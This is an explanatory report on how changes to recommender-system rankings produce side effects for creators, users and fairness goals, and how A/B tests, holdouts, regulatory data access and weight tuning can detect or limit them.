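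The rise for conspiracy-oriented channels on Reddit looks like a harmful side effect, and Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations. The channels may have adapted by deleting their most extreme videos and making milder ones that YouTube would still recommend. Many of the labelled videos missing from the channels' pages had indeed been deleted or made private. The other possible explanation is displacement. YouTube may have filled the gaps in its recommendations with the next most similar videos, which often came from the same channels.

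However, the 16% rise is relative to what the model predicted from the overall amount of YouTube linking. On average, the channels' share of YouTube links on Reddit rose only from 0.191% to 0.201%, while YouTube links fell from 9.0% to 8.0% of submissions. Multiplying these averages suggests that links to the channels fell from about 17 to 16 per 100,000 submissions, so people were probably not seeing more of these videos on Reddit.

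The study can't show how many people watched the videos, and it had no data from Facebook or private groups, where conspiracy communities may have moved. Mainstream news is also an imperfect comparison because it may have gained some of the recommendations the other videos lost. Later evidence on YouTube itself is mixed. *Systematic review*, which surveys research on YouTube's recommendations, describes a study in which conspiracy recommendations became less common over time but still appeared for people who started from a conspiracy video.

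Deleting a video can provoke a stronger reaction than demoting it. In May 2020 YouTube removed *Plandemic*, a film with false claims about COVID-19. Links to the original upload stopped almost at once, but people reposted the film on YouTube and shared those copies for the rest of the month. Others linked to it on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. Buntain and colleagues suggest that demotion might have avoided this reaction, which is plausible but untested.

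### Creators who follow the money

Creators can also take their work elsewhere. In 2017 several large advertisers boycotted YouTube because their advertisements had appeared beside objectionable videos. YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money from advertising, and many creators risked losing income. ZEW's *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon* describes a study of what happened next on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators by subscription.

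A study of over 2.8 million items that creators posted between August 2017 and August 2018 found that Patreon gained creators, content and audience after YouTube changed its rules. Toxicity on Patreon also increased. Creators who used both sites were not necessarily more toxic than others, but more content and a larger audience brought more toxic content in total.

YouTube changed which creators got paid as well as which got recommended, so the result may not apply to a change in ranking alone. The result does show that a platform can improve its own figures partly by moving a problem to a smaller site with fewer moderators. At the time, Germany's law against online hate applied only to platforms with over two million users in the country, so it did not cover many of the sites creators might move to.

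### Measuring how creators respond

Creators respond to exposure by changing how much they make as well as what they make. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of video platforms. In one, creators whose videos got extra exposure made significantly more videos, with no loss of quality. In the other, a field experiment, recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce the number of new videos people made. Yao, Liao and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, report similar patterns on Instagram but can't publish the details because of a confidentiality agreement.

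Their own model implies that making recommendations more satisfying can reduce output. Each creator chooses how much to post, and the attention a creator gets from one user is

own output × match with the user ÷ total of (output × match) over all creators

In a simple case, two creators each suit a different one of two users, and posting costs each creator half the square of their output. If the recommender ignores taste and splits each user's attention evenly, each creator's best output is 0.71. If it sends 90% of each user's attention to the creator who suits them, users are much better matched, but each creator's best output falls 40%, to 0.42. This is because a creator who already has most of one user's attention gains little from posting more and can hardly win over the other user.

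A platform that ranked purely for immediate satisfaction could therefore end up with less to recommend. Whether that would matter depends on how much surplus content it had. The model also assumes that the topic and quality of each creator's work stay fixed, so it leaves out the kind of adaptation that Facebook saw after 2018.

Measuring creators' response directly takes a long time. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a test on Kwai, a short-video platform with over 10 million creators, in which a second recommender looked for suitable viewers for each new video. The researchers assigned users and creators to groups together and gave the second recommender 2% of exposures. Their main measure for creators was the number active each day, but they say a single experiment can rarely detect a change in it because creators' activity rises so gradually. They relied instead on whether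 new videos reached more viewers, which shows that creators had a reason to post more but doesn't establish whether they did.

Simulations can run for many rounds but replace the creators with software. *CHASE* simulated 20 rounds of rewriting for a language-model ranker. The features that ranked well gradually became a worse guide to quality as rated by independent judges, although the pattern varied considerably across the six subject areas. Control experiments indicated that the ranking caused the decline, rather than rewriting itself. Human creators have reputations and tastes, which may slow this drift or stop it earlier.

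Creators also act on what they believe about an algorithm, whether or not they are right. *Learning the algorithm* (Urban, 2026) analysed 179 YouTube videos about the platform's algorithm and found that they commonly present visibility as something creators can earn by studying metrics and adjusting strategy. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) asks creators whether they think inappropriate comments bring their posts more exposure. Creators who think so have a reason to leave such comments up, even if the platform gives them no weight. A platform that removes a harmful term from its ranking formula may therefore have to persuade creators that it is gone before they stop optimising for it.

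Platforms can also reward creators with money instead of exposure. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that rewards good work with a larger audience, which sometimes means showing posts to people who have little interest in them. When the platform in the model can pay creators directly, it makes fewer of these recommendations.

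## Sharing exposure more widely: diversity and fairness goals

Creators tend to post more when more people see their work, so some platforms reserve part of the feed for new or less popular creators. Other platforms try to show each user a wider range of subjects, or to serve people with unusual tastes as well as everyone else. All these goals spread exposure more widely. Their shared side effect is that extra views for one creator come mostly at the expense of others, because people view a limited number of posts each day.

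### Four goals that can conflict

"Diversity" and "fairness" can refer to any of these goals:

- variety within one user's feed, such as more subjects or sources
- variety across users, so that different people see different things
- fair exposure for creators
- equal quality of service for different groups of users

Progress on one diversity or fairness goal can undo progress on another. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B instead, each person's choices become more varied, but everyone now consumes the same things and the creators of C and D lose their audience.

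Fairness to creators also has competing definitions. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) defines it as an equal chance of exposure for all providers, whereas Spotify's definition of a fair playlist requires only a mix of artists with different levels of popularity. The same survey defines fairness to users as having no unequal effects on protected groups, such as women or ethnic minorities. This matters most where recommendations affect people's livelihoods. Stray and colleagues point out that recommenders that promote job openings, for example, may discriminate if they ignore how the openings are distributed between these groups.

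### Who loses the exposure

In an invented example, a platform's users view 1,000,000 posts a day. Top creators get 600,000 of these views, mid-sized creators 300,000 and new creators 100,000. If the platform doubles the new creators' share, the others lose 100,000 views between them. Who loses most depends on the rule:

| Rule | Top creators | Mid-sized creators | New creators |
|---|---|---|---|
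| Before the change | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| All others lose the same percentage | 533,333 (−11%) | 266,667 (−11%) | 200,000 |
| Top creators lose nothing | 600,000 | 200,000 (−33%) | 200,000 |
| Mid-sized creators lose nothing | 500,000 (−17%) | 300,000 | 200,000 |

People would have to view 10% more posts in total for nobody to lose exposure. Even the sleep reminders in China, which had unusually large effects, raised total use by only about 2%.

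A platform that simply adds a bonus to new creators' scores could unintentionally protect its top creators. The boosted posts displace the lowest-ranked posts that people would otherwise have seen. Top creators' posts usually rank well above those, so mid-sized creators may bear most of the loss.

The number of creators in each group matters too. Suppose there are 1,000 mid-sized creators and 100,000 new ones, and the top creators lose nothing. Mid-sized creators fall from an average of 300 views a day to 200, while new creators rise from one to two. One extra view is unlikely to encourage new creators, but losing a third of their views might persuade some mid-sized creators to stop posting.

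*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models what happens when creators leave for lack of exposure. One of its three creators appeals to most users, another makes niche content that a small group values highly, and the last makes low-quality content that no group prefers. When each user gets what suits them best, the popular creator receives about 95% of exposure, the niche creator 5% and the low-quality creator none. The probability that a creator stays is

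1 ÷ [1 + exp(−100 × (exposure − 0.10))]

Raising the niche creator's exposure from 5% to 12% would increase their chance of staying from about 0.5% to 88%. Guaranteeing every creator at least 12% would therefore probably keep the niche content on the platform, but it would also give 12% of views to content that no group prefers. The platform could limit the guarantee to creators whom some group values, if it can identify them before they leave.

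### Fairness to artists on Spotify

A music service needs both artists and listeners, and neither will stay if the recommender serves only the other. Yet music markets tend towards "superstar economics", in which a few stars get most of the attention, as Stray and colleagues note in *What are you optimizing for?*

In *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (2018), Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues estimated how much listeners would lose if Spotify recommended fairer playlists. They used past data to predict how people would respond to different recommendation rules, instead of testing each rule on real listeners. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), the data covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists, and very few of the playlists that best suited a listener also scored highly on fairness.

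Choosing Spotify playlists for fairness alone reduced estimated satisfaction by 35%. But satisfaction did not fall significantly as long as fairness made up no more than 20% of the score used to choose them.

Adjusting the weight to each listener worked better than using the same weight for everyone, because some people are more willing than others to hear less popular artists. This limits the downside for listeners, but it also means those artists mostly reach people who already like to explore, and have less chance to win over anyone else.

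These results are predictions from past behaviour, so they can't show how listeners or artists would adapt. The fairness score also measures playlists, not the exposure of individual artists. If every playlist included the same few little-known musicians, all the playlists could count as fair while thousands of other artists gained no exposure.

### Popular or personalised podcasts

Holtz and colleagues ran a live experiment on Spotify from 18 April to 2 May 2019. It included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". For some users, a model chose the podcasts using their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

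The company's only aim was to increase podcast listening, but the experiment shows how the two types of recommendation affect different kinds of diversity:

| Outcome | Effect of personalising |
|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | +28.9% |
| Variety within each listener's podcasts | −11.5% |
| Variety across listeners | +6.0% |
| Concentration on popular podcasts (Gini coefficient) | Down from 0.692 to 0.642 |

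A Gini coefficient of 0 means that every podcast gets the same number of streams, and 1 means that a single podcast gets them all. To measure variety within a person's listening, the researchers used entropy:

variety = −(s₁ × ln s₁ + s₂ × ln s₂ + …)

Each s is the share of the person's streams in one category, such as comedy or true crime. A person who streams only comedy scores 0, and one who splits their streams equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69.

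A platform could widen the variety each person hears by switching from personalised suggestions to popular ones. By these figures, variety per listener would rise by about 13%, but listening would fall by about 22%. Listeners would also become more alike in what they listen to, and less popular podcasts would lose some of their share.

The choice of measure can even reverse the result. The 11.5% fall covers only people who streamed at least one podcast. Among all users, average variety rose by 21%, because people who streamed nothing scored 0 and personalisation reduced their number. Personalisation also attracted new listeners, who may have had narrower interests, and this could explain the fall among listeners. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either set of suggestions, and found that their variety also fell.

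The suggestions also affected what people chose elsewhere in the app, where variety within each listener's podcasts was 3.3% lower with personalisation. But these effects shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment, unlike the effects of the sleep reminders. They may have faded because Spotify chose the suggestions using data from before the experiment and did not update them as people listened, so recommendations and listening had less chance to reinforce each other.

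### Does diversity help keep users?

A diversity goal could improve retention as a side effect if variety makes people more likely to stay. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave the service and more likely to become paying subscribers.

This association doesn't establish that variety kept people on Spotify, since keen music fans may both explore more and stay longer. People who diversified their listening did so by relying less on recommendations and choosing more music themselves, so a recommender that adds variety for them might not have the same benefit. Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment, which showed that recommendations were more effective for users with less diverse tastes, but it didn't test whether variety keeps people on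 Spotify.

If the link is causal, the personalised podcasts may have increased listening but reduced later subscriptions. A two-week experiment could easily miss that drop.

### Live tests of promoting creators and new posts

Extra exposure encourages creators to produce more, but a platform may need to provide a lot of it. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school describes an experiment in which a platform promoted the videos of more than 480,000 small creators and compared them with the same number of creators who were not promoted. The promoted creators received 266% more exposure and 290% more new followers. They made 5.9% more videos, with no loss of quality as measured by likes, comments and forwards.

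The platform gave these creators about 3.7 times their usual exposure and got about 6% more videos. Comparing small creators with one another doesn't show what larger creators lost. It may also exaggerate the benefit, since the boosted creators could have taken some of their extra views from small creators without the boost.

A platform can instead make room for other creators by restricting its most popular ones. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes the field experiment on popular videos mentioned earlier, in which one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms stopped recommending some very popular creators to one group of users. The experiment implies that restricting popular creators can bring more new work while reducing viewing somewhat.

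Viewers benefit from having many creators to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a two-month experiment in which some viewers could receive posts from 70% of a platform's creators and others from only 10%. Viewers in the 10% group engaged less with new and little-known posts. Their number of brief views hardly changed, but they watched fewer of these posts to the end. This supports the case for keeping small creators on a platform, although losing 10% of creators would matter much less than losing most of them.

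Kwai's second recommender is a more modest intervention, since it aims to show each new video to only 200 viewers. It gives more weight to likes and comments, and less to watch time, than the main recommender does, because creators can't see watch time. In a week-long test, the first version increased the number of new videos that reached 1,000 views by 11.7%, and four later versions added smaller gains. The main recommender must have supplied most of those views by recommending the videos after their initial exposure.

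In a longer test of the final version, creators responded to the extra attention. The number who posted each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher after 21 days. *Creator-Side Recommender System* states that users' activity and watch time did not fall, but gives no figures for this or for the exposure that established creators or older videos lost. Creators might eventually learn to make videos that provoke comments, as publishers did after Facebook's 2018 change, but three weeks is probably too short for that to appear.

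Some viewers could also have carried far more of the burden than others. Without a limit of ten new videos per person, the system would have assigned more than 10,000 to some users and none to many others.

### Serving neglected groups of users

A test on Instagram Reels, which Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, aimed to serve neglected groups of users better. Their method gives each group a weight and updates it regularly:

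new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−α × satisfaction)

The constant α sets how fast the weights adjust. If α is 0.5 and two groups start with equal weights and have constant satisfaction scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the less satisfied group has about 2.7 times the weight of the other after five updates.

Instagram normally considered only the best-matching 1% of new posts for each user. In the test, it considered a larger share for groups with high weights, which gave creators a better chance of reaching them. Over three weeks, the share of views that led to a like rose by 1.13%, views of new posts rose by 0.76%, and the average user watched videos on 0.71% more topics. The like rate rose by 0.43% in the five largest groups and by 1.36% in the smallest ones, so the gap between them narrowed without an average loss for the larger groups.

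Creators benefited less evenly. The number of active creators with more than 1,000 followers rose by 0.17%, compared with 0.06% for the rest. If this difference is real, a change that promoted new posts slightly favoured creators who already had an audience. This could happen because popular creators publish new posts too, and the test didn't reserve any exposure for new creators. But both increases are tiny, and the researchers don't claim that either is statistically significant.

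The satisfaction score has a weakness as a measure of equal service. Every day, the researchers compared each group's like rate with that group's own average over the previous two days. Groups whose like rate had recently fallen therefore received extra weight, but a group that the recommender had always served badly might receive none.

### When a fairness rule harms another group

A rule that helps one group can harm another that nobody is monitoring. Yao and colleagues show this in a simulation with 2,000 users in ten groups, the largest with 1,000 members and the smallest with ten. The 200 simulated creators all begin by making content for the largest group, then adapt to the platform's rules. The researchers tried three ways of getting creators to serve neglected groups:

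| Rule | Effect on groups |
|---|---|
| Reward creators more for serving neglected groups | Small groups gained and larger groups lost a little |
| Change how strongly each group's exposure depends on how well a creator matches its tastes | Gaps between groups widened |
| Change how many creators can reach each group | All groups gained |

All three rules increased total satisfaction, so a platform measuring only the total would have approved them all. Checking only the small groups would have missed the loss to larger groups under the reward rule. The rule that widened the gaps is the most worrying because it had the same aim and the same kind of group weights as the rule that helped everyone.

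The simulated losses depend on invented tastes and on assumptions about how creators behave, so they don't show how common such harm is on real platforms. But the Instagram test could have missed such harm among the smallest groups. The researchers divided users into more than 10,000 groups by characteristics such as country, gender and activity, then kept only the few hundred with enough members. The results don't separately measure the effects on people in the dropped groups, some of whom may have had the tastes that the recommender served worst.

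## Detecting side effects in experiments

Platforms usually test a new ranking by giving it to a random sample of users and keeping a similar sample on the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the ranking. Teams choose success metrics, which they hope to improve, and guardrail metrics, which they monitor so that they can stop the change if any of these get worse.

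Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, who work at Spotify, give an example from the company in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024). A team tries to increase the minutes people spend on music and uses podcast minutes as a guardrail, because music listening could replace podcast listening.

### How many users a test needs

Tracking more guardrail metrics makes a team more likely to catch a real harm, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team tests 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% level and the new ranking affects none of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real metrics are correlated, since people who watch more videos also tend to click "like" more often, so the true figure is usually lower.

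Small harms are hard to detect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, a standard approximation is

users needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. This number of users gives the test a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the 5% level. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,800 people per group, and an effect half as large takes four times as many.

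Surveying the same people before and after the test lowers these sample sizes, because much of the difference between people existed before the test. Somebody who dislikes the other party in September usually still does in January. The analysis can subtract what each person's earlier answer predicts, which leaves 1 − r² of the original variance, where r is the correlation between the two answers. With an r of 0.8, about 6,400 people per group are enough. This method helped the Prosocial Ranking Challenge detect an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations with fewer than 10,000 people in six groups. It requires an extra survey, which some participants won't finish.

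Limiting false alarms also takes more users. Dividing a 5% significance level equally among 20 metrics leaves 0.25% for each. With 17,800 users per group, the chance of detecting a real harm of 0.03 standard deviations then falls from 80% to about 42%. Restoring the 80% chance takes nearly twice as many users.

### Ruling out harm

If a guardrail metric shows no significant fall, the change may be harmless or the test may be too small to detect the harm. Meta (2022), for example, reported that it had substantially reduced the number of notifications Instagram sent, with no decline in engagement. Such a claim is much stronger if the team ruled out any fall large enough to matter than if it found no statistically significant fall.

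A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out harm beyond a set margin. If the margin is a 1% fall in watch time, the guardrail passes at the 5% level only if the estimated change minus 1.64 standard errors is above −1%. With an estimate of −0.2% and a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the lower limit is −0.7% and the guardrail passes. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the limit is −1.2% and it fails. An ordinary test would find no significant fall in either case, so a team that relied on it could get a risky change approved by running a small experiment.

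Spotify's published rule recommends launching a change only if:

- at least one success metric is significantly better
- every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test
- no success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse
- no quality check finds a fault in the experiment

Deterioration metrics include extra outcomes such as the share of users whose app crashes. One quality check tests whether the group sizes match those expected from random assignment.

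Since a change has to pass every guardrail, adding more guardrails doesn't make a harmful change more likely to be approved. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the non-inferiority tests therefore need no correction for false approvals. But each extra guardrail makes a harmless change more likely to fail. If ten unrelated guardrails each have a power of 80%, the chance that a harmless change passes all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. To raise that chance to 80%, each test needs a power of about 98%, which takes more than twice as many users.

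Spotify's rule advises against launching a change that causes a statistically significant fall in watch time, even if the fall is within the rule's margin. For example, if watch time falls by 0.6% in a test with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the fall is within the 1% margin but statistically significant, so the rule advises against launching. A platform that wanted to give up a little watch time for a more civil feed would have to change the rule or override it.

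### Outcomes nobody measures

An app can record time spent and crashes automatically, but the platform has to ask users whether they feel lonely or harassed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Meta has regularly surveyed Facebook and Instagram users about what they had experienced in the previous seven days, including bullying, misinformation and links to pages with too many ads. YouTube has asked users whether that day's home page had too many clickbait videos or too few videos from new channels.

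Surveys need a lot of users. If 5% of people respond, getting 17,800 answers per group requires asking 356,000 people per group. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' feelings about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Narrow questions are more likely than broad ones to detect a change. When Instagram hid like counts, people's reports of comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't measurably change. However, researchers have to anticipate a side effect to ask a narrow question about it. In one experiment, hiding toxic posts made people lonelier, but the main survey in the first wave didn't cover loneliness.

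Averages can also hide a serious harm to a few users. If a change harms 10% of users by 0.3 standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else, the average harm is 0.03 standard deviations, which takes about 17,800 users per group to detect. A team that knew which users to check would need only about 180 of them per group.

The right subgroup is hard to find because testing each additional one brings more false alarms. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, staff from several platforms said they often saw large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others thought such differences were rare.

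### Effects that take months

In the two clearest public cases, short and long tests gave opposite results. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced activity at three weeks but increased it by three months, while Facebook's removal of quality terms increased activity at one month but reduced it by two years. A team that looked only at early activity could have rejected the first change and approved the second.

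An effect can also grow without changing direction. In Facebook's 2018 test of a nearly chronological feed, the drop in time spent became larger.

People may react to individual posts at once but take months to decide that a feed is no longer worth opening, which would explain both reversals. These cases show that short tests can mislead, but not how often, because companies publish few long tests and a surprising reversal is more likely to attract attention than a long test that confirms the short one.

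The usual remedy is a holdout group. If the platform records the outcome automatically, the group can be fairly small, because millions of other users provide the comparison. About 8,900 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. A holdout can also detect effects that outlast a temporary change, such as the extra late-night viewing after China's sleep reminders.

Engineers have to keep the old ranking running for the holdout group, and those users miss any improvements. A holdout often covers every change a team made over six months or a year, so it can show that something did harm without showing which change caused it. If the old ranking drives away its least satisfied users, a survey of those who remain would make it look better than it was.

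### Creators and friends who link the groups

Even a long test misses much of how creators respond to a new ranking, because both groups see posts by the same creators.

One remedy is to randomise creators, for example by promoting the posts of some and not others. However, creators compete for the same places, so the comparison can overstate the effect of promotion. Suppose two groups of creators each receive 500,000 views a day, and promoting one group moves 50,000 views to it from the other. The promoted group ends up with 100,000 more views than the other, although promoting both groups would have gained neither any views.

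Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a partial solution from research on ranking at companies such as Meta and LinkedIn. The system orders the posts by both rankings, then merges the two lists in a way that limits how much one group of creators affects the other. This doesn't work for a recommender that shows only one item at a time.

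A platform can instead give the new ranking to whole regions or countries, so that local creators have a reason to adapt. But people in one region resemble each other and experience the same elections and holidays, so each additional user adds less information. If 0.1% of the variation in an outcome is between regions, 200,000 users in 20 regions provide about as much information as 18,000 users assigned individually. Creators with an international audience still serve users with both the old and new rankings.

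Friendships also link the groups, which can make a test underestimate a side effect. Suppose a new ranking makes people write four fewer comments a month, and they would write another six fewer if all their friends had it too, because they would receive fewer replies. Launching it for everyone would reduce comments by ten per person each month. In a test where half of each person's friends have the new ranking, people with it write seven fewer comments and people without it write three fewer, so the measured difference is only four.

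Assigning everyone in a cluster of friends to the same condition reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, because clusters are never completely separate. The estimate is also less precise, because there are fewer clusters than people.

### Rankings that learn from both groups

The test groups can affect each other even if their members have no contact, because platforms often retrain both rankings on data from everyone in the test. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In their model, a user's outcome depends on the ranking, the number of items available to it and what it learns from other users' data.

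An invented example based on this model shows how the error can reverse a result. A new ranking shows people more untested posts, which they enjoy less, so the average outcome before any learning is 10 instead of 12. But reactions to untested posts are informative. Learning adds 4 points if all the data come from users of the new ranking and 1 point if they all come from users of the old one. With half the users in each group, the results would be:

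| Design | New ranking | Old ranking | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of switching everyone | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| Ordinary test with shared data | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2 |
| Separate training data | 12 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| Clusters, with 10% of learning from other clusters | 13.85 | 13.15 | +0.7 |

The ordinary test makes a beneficial change look harmful because both rankings train on the same data, so the old ranking benefits from the new one's exploration without the drawbacks of exploring. Training them on separate data prevents this, but each ranking then learns from half as many people, which hurts the new one more. Clustering works best here only because very little of what is learned in one cluster carries over to the others.

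Another option is to divide the items as well as the users, so that each half of the users sees only its own half of the posts. This separates the groups more fully but makes both feeds worse. In the main comparison in a simulation by Brennan and colleagues, with 100 users and 1,000 items, dividing both reduced the error most and clustering reduced it least. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated how often users accepted recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The simulation is very small, and the ranking of the designs depended on its settings.

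Some evidence of the same problem comes from a large commercial recommender. In a test randomised by country, the platform boosted recently published posts in a quarter of its traffic. Among the countries without the boost, those whose viewing overlapped more with the boosted countries engaged more with recent posts. The old ranking had apparently learned from the boost, which would make the boost's effect look smaller than it was. This is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues don't treat it as rigorous proof.

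*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely isolating the groups is often infeasible, and so examines when an ordinary test still picks the better algorithm despite the bias. Such a test may be enough for choosing between two rankings, but a non-inferiority test also needs a reliable estimate of how large the harm is.

### What outside researchers can find out

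Most of these designs need the platform's cooperation. Researchers outside the company have several other methods:

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | How people respond when researchers change their feeds at random | Relies on volunteers, mostly on computers |
| Audit with automated accounts | What the platform recommends to accounts with scripted habits | Can't measure effects on people |
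| Audit of published code | Which predictions and rules the ranking uses | Live weights and settings may be missing |
| Analysis of public posts | How posts and reactions change over time | Doesn't show who saw what |
| Internal data under EU law | What individuals saw, and the results of the platform's own tests | Needs a regulator's approval |

Browser extensions provide the best causal evidence that outside researchers can gather without the platform's help, but they test the researchers' ranking rather than the one the platform launches. Public posts can show what happened after a platform launched a new ranking, including how publishers responded, but the ranking's effects can be hard to separate from those of elections and other news.

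Public data have also become harder to get. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether new protections work, such as the default time limits for American teenagers that Meta agreed to in 2026, subject to court approval. The test result for TikTok's earlier time limit became public only through a lawsuit.

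The EU's Digital Services Act could give outsiders much better evidence. By September 2026 it covered some 25 very large platforms and search engines (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Article 40 requires these services to give eligible researchers public data, such as posts and their likes. With a regulator's approval, researchers can also get internal data, including what individual users saw and the results of tests on algorithms, according to a European Commission representative in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

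Internal data could include the long-running holdout experiments that companies rarely publish. Researchers need to know what data they can ask for, so platforms have to publish catalogues of it. The research must also help detect or understand "systemic risks" to society. A study of how a new ranking affects teenagers' mental health would easily qualify, but one about small creators losing views might not.

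The approval process is slow and largely untested. Most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland, where the regulator assesses the application and then sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for amendments, and the dispute may go to mediation. By about mid-2026, the Irish regulator had issued no formal requests and had reportedly rejected one application, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

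Even after approval, researchers depend on the platform to supply accurate data about itself. Alliancy reports that researchers can compare this data with other sources, such as transparency reports, court documents and the Commission's public database of over 45 billion moderation decisions. These sources cannot replace a missing experiment.

Access to public data is further along, but also disputed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making such access too difficult. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix this. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes how X promised free access to generous volumes of data, faster decisions on applications, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X had six months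 to carry out the plan, followed by an external audit, and that the EU board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

Samuel also cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms, which recorded no case of X giving an applicant direct access. Frustrated applicants may be more likely to send in their emails, but that alone would hardly explain why there were no approvals at all.

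The Commission is also investigating how Meta treats political content and whether outsiders have a suitable tool for monitoring elections in real time. Both parts of the case were still open at the end of November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

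## Limiting side effects: constraints, weights, reversal and outside review

A platform that finds a harmful side effect can change the weights in its ranking formula, limit how far other outcomes may fall, or withdraw the change. It can also leave some decisions to users or to a panel of people affected by the ranking. The European Union and some US states also impose legal duties on platforms.

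### Changing the weights

The value model is already a weighted sum, so the simplest remedy is to add a term for the affected outcome or adjust an existing weight. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually choose the weights by hand, using tests, surveys and their own judgement. Automated methods typically can't account for producers gaming the ranking, but people may be better at anticipating it.

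The effect of a weight is hard to predict. Suppose the platform ranks the ten-place feed by engagement + civility + w × accuracy. If w is below 0.25, health myths fill the feed. Between 0.25 and 1, family photos fill it, and above 1, reliable political reporting does. Average accuracy jumps from 1 to 5 to 9 as w rises, and no weight guarantees a mixture. A real feed changes more smoothly, but its designers still have to test different weights to learn their effects.

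Pinterest has partly automated this search for its home feed, as Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. Their system adjusts two weights, one on predicted saves and one on predicted views of related posts. For 1.25% of requests, it picks one of 49 combinations of weights at random and records what the user does. A model learns from these records which combination suits which user and situation, and then chooses the weights that maximise

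α × chance of viewing a related post + (1 − α) × chance of saving a post

The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much each goal counts. The team tried 25 values of α on stored data and discarded any that another value matched or beat on both goals. The remaining options form a Pareto frontier, where improving one goal means giving up some of the other. Managers can choose a point on the frontier, and change it later, without retraining any model.

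In a two-week live test, each version received 1% of the home feed's traffic:

| Outcome | α = 0.17 | α = 0.21 | α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | +2.26% | +1.35% | +0.66% |
| Views of related posts | −0.21% | −0.04% | +0.30% |
| Successful sessions | −0.09% | −0.02% | +0.13% |

A session is successful if it has at least one key positive action, so all three outcomes are forms of engagement. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimises immediate responses and doesn't capture effects on retention.

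The frontier is only as accurate as the predictions it is based on. The team reports high correlations between predicted and live results, but each correlation covers just three settings, and predictions can correlate well with results while having the wrong sign. This happened in a second test, which used different settings for different groups of users. For the least active users, the model predicted that two of the settings would raise saves by 3.12% and 0.70%, but saves fell by 1.42% and 2.44%, even though the correlation for this group was 0.93. Some of the gap may be noise, since these users probably save few posts.

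Adding a penalty for harm can also have no effect at all. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends harmful items itself. Users who ignore its recommendations choose something from the wider internet, and a share h of those choices are harmful. The platform maximises

P(click) − λ × P(harm), where P(harm) = [1 − P(click)] × h

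Here λ is the size of the penalty. The objective can be rewritten as (1 + λh) × P(click) − λh. If users' tastes are fixed, h is a constant, so the ranking that gets the most clicks is best whatever the penalty. The penalty matters only if the recommender accounts for how its recommendations change users' tastes, and therefore h. In tests on film data with simulated users, algorithms that accounted for this performed up to 77% better than the alternatives. The theorem wouldn't hold for a platform that recommends harmful items itself, because a penalty could then lower those items in the ranking.

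### Setting a floor

A constraint works the other way round from a weight. The platform decides what outcome it will accept, and the system finds the weight that achieves it. The problem is to maximise a goal G while a second outcome S stays at or above a floor c. The standard way to solve it uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = G(x) + λ × [S(x) − c], with λ ≥ 0

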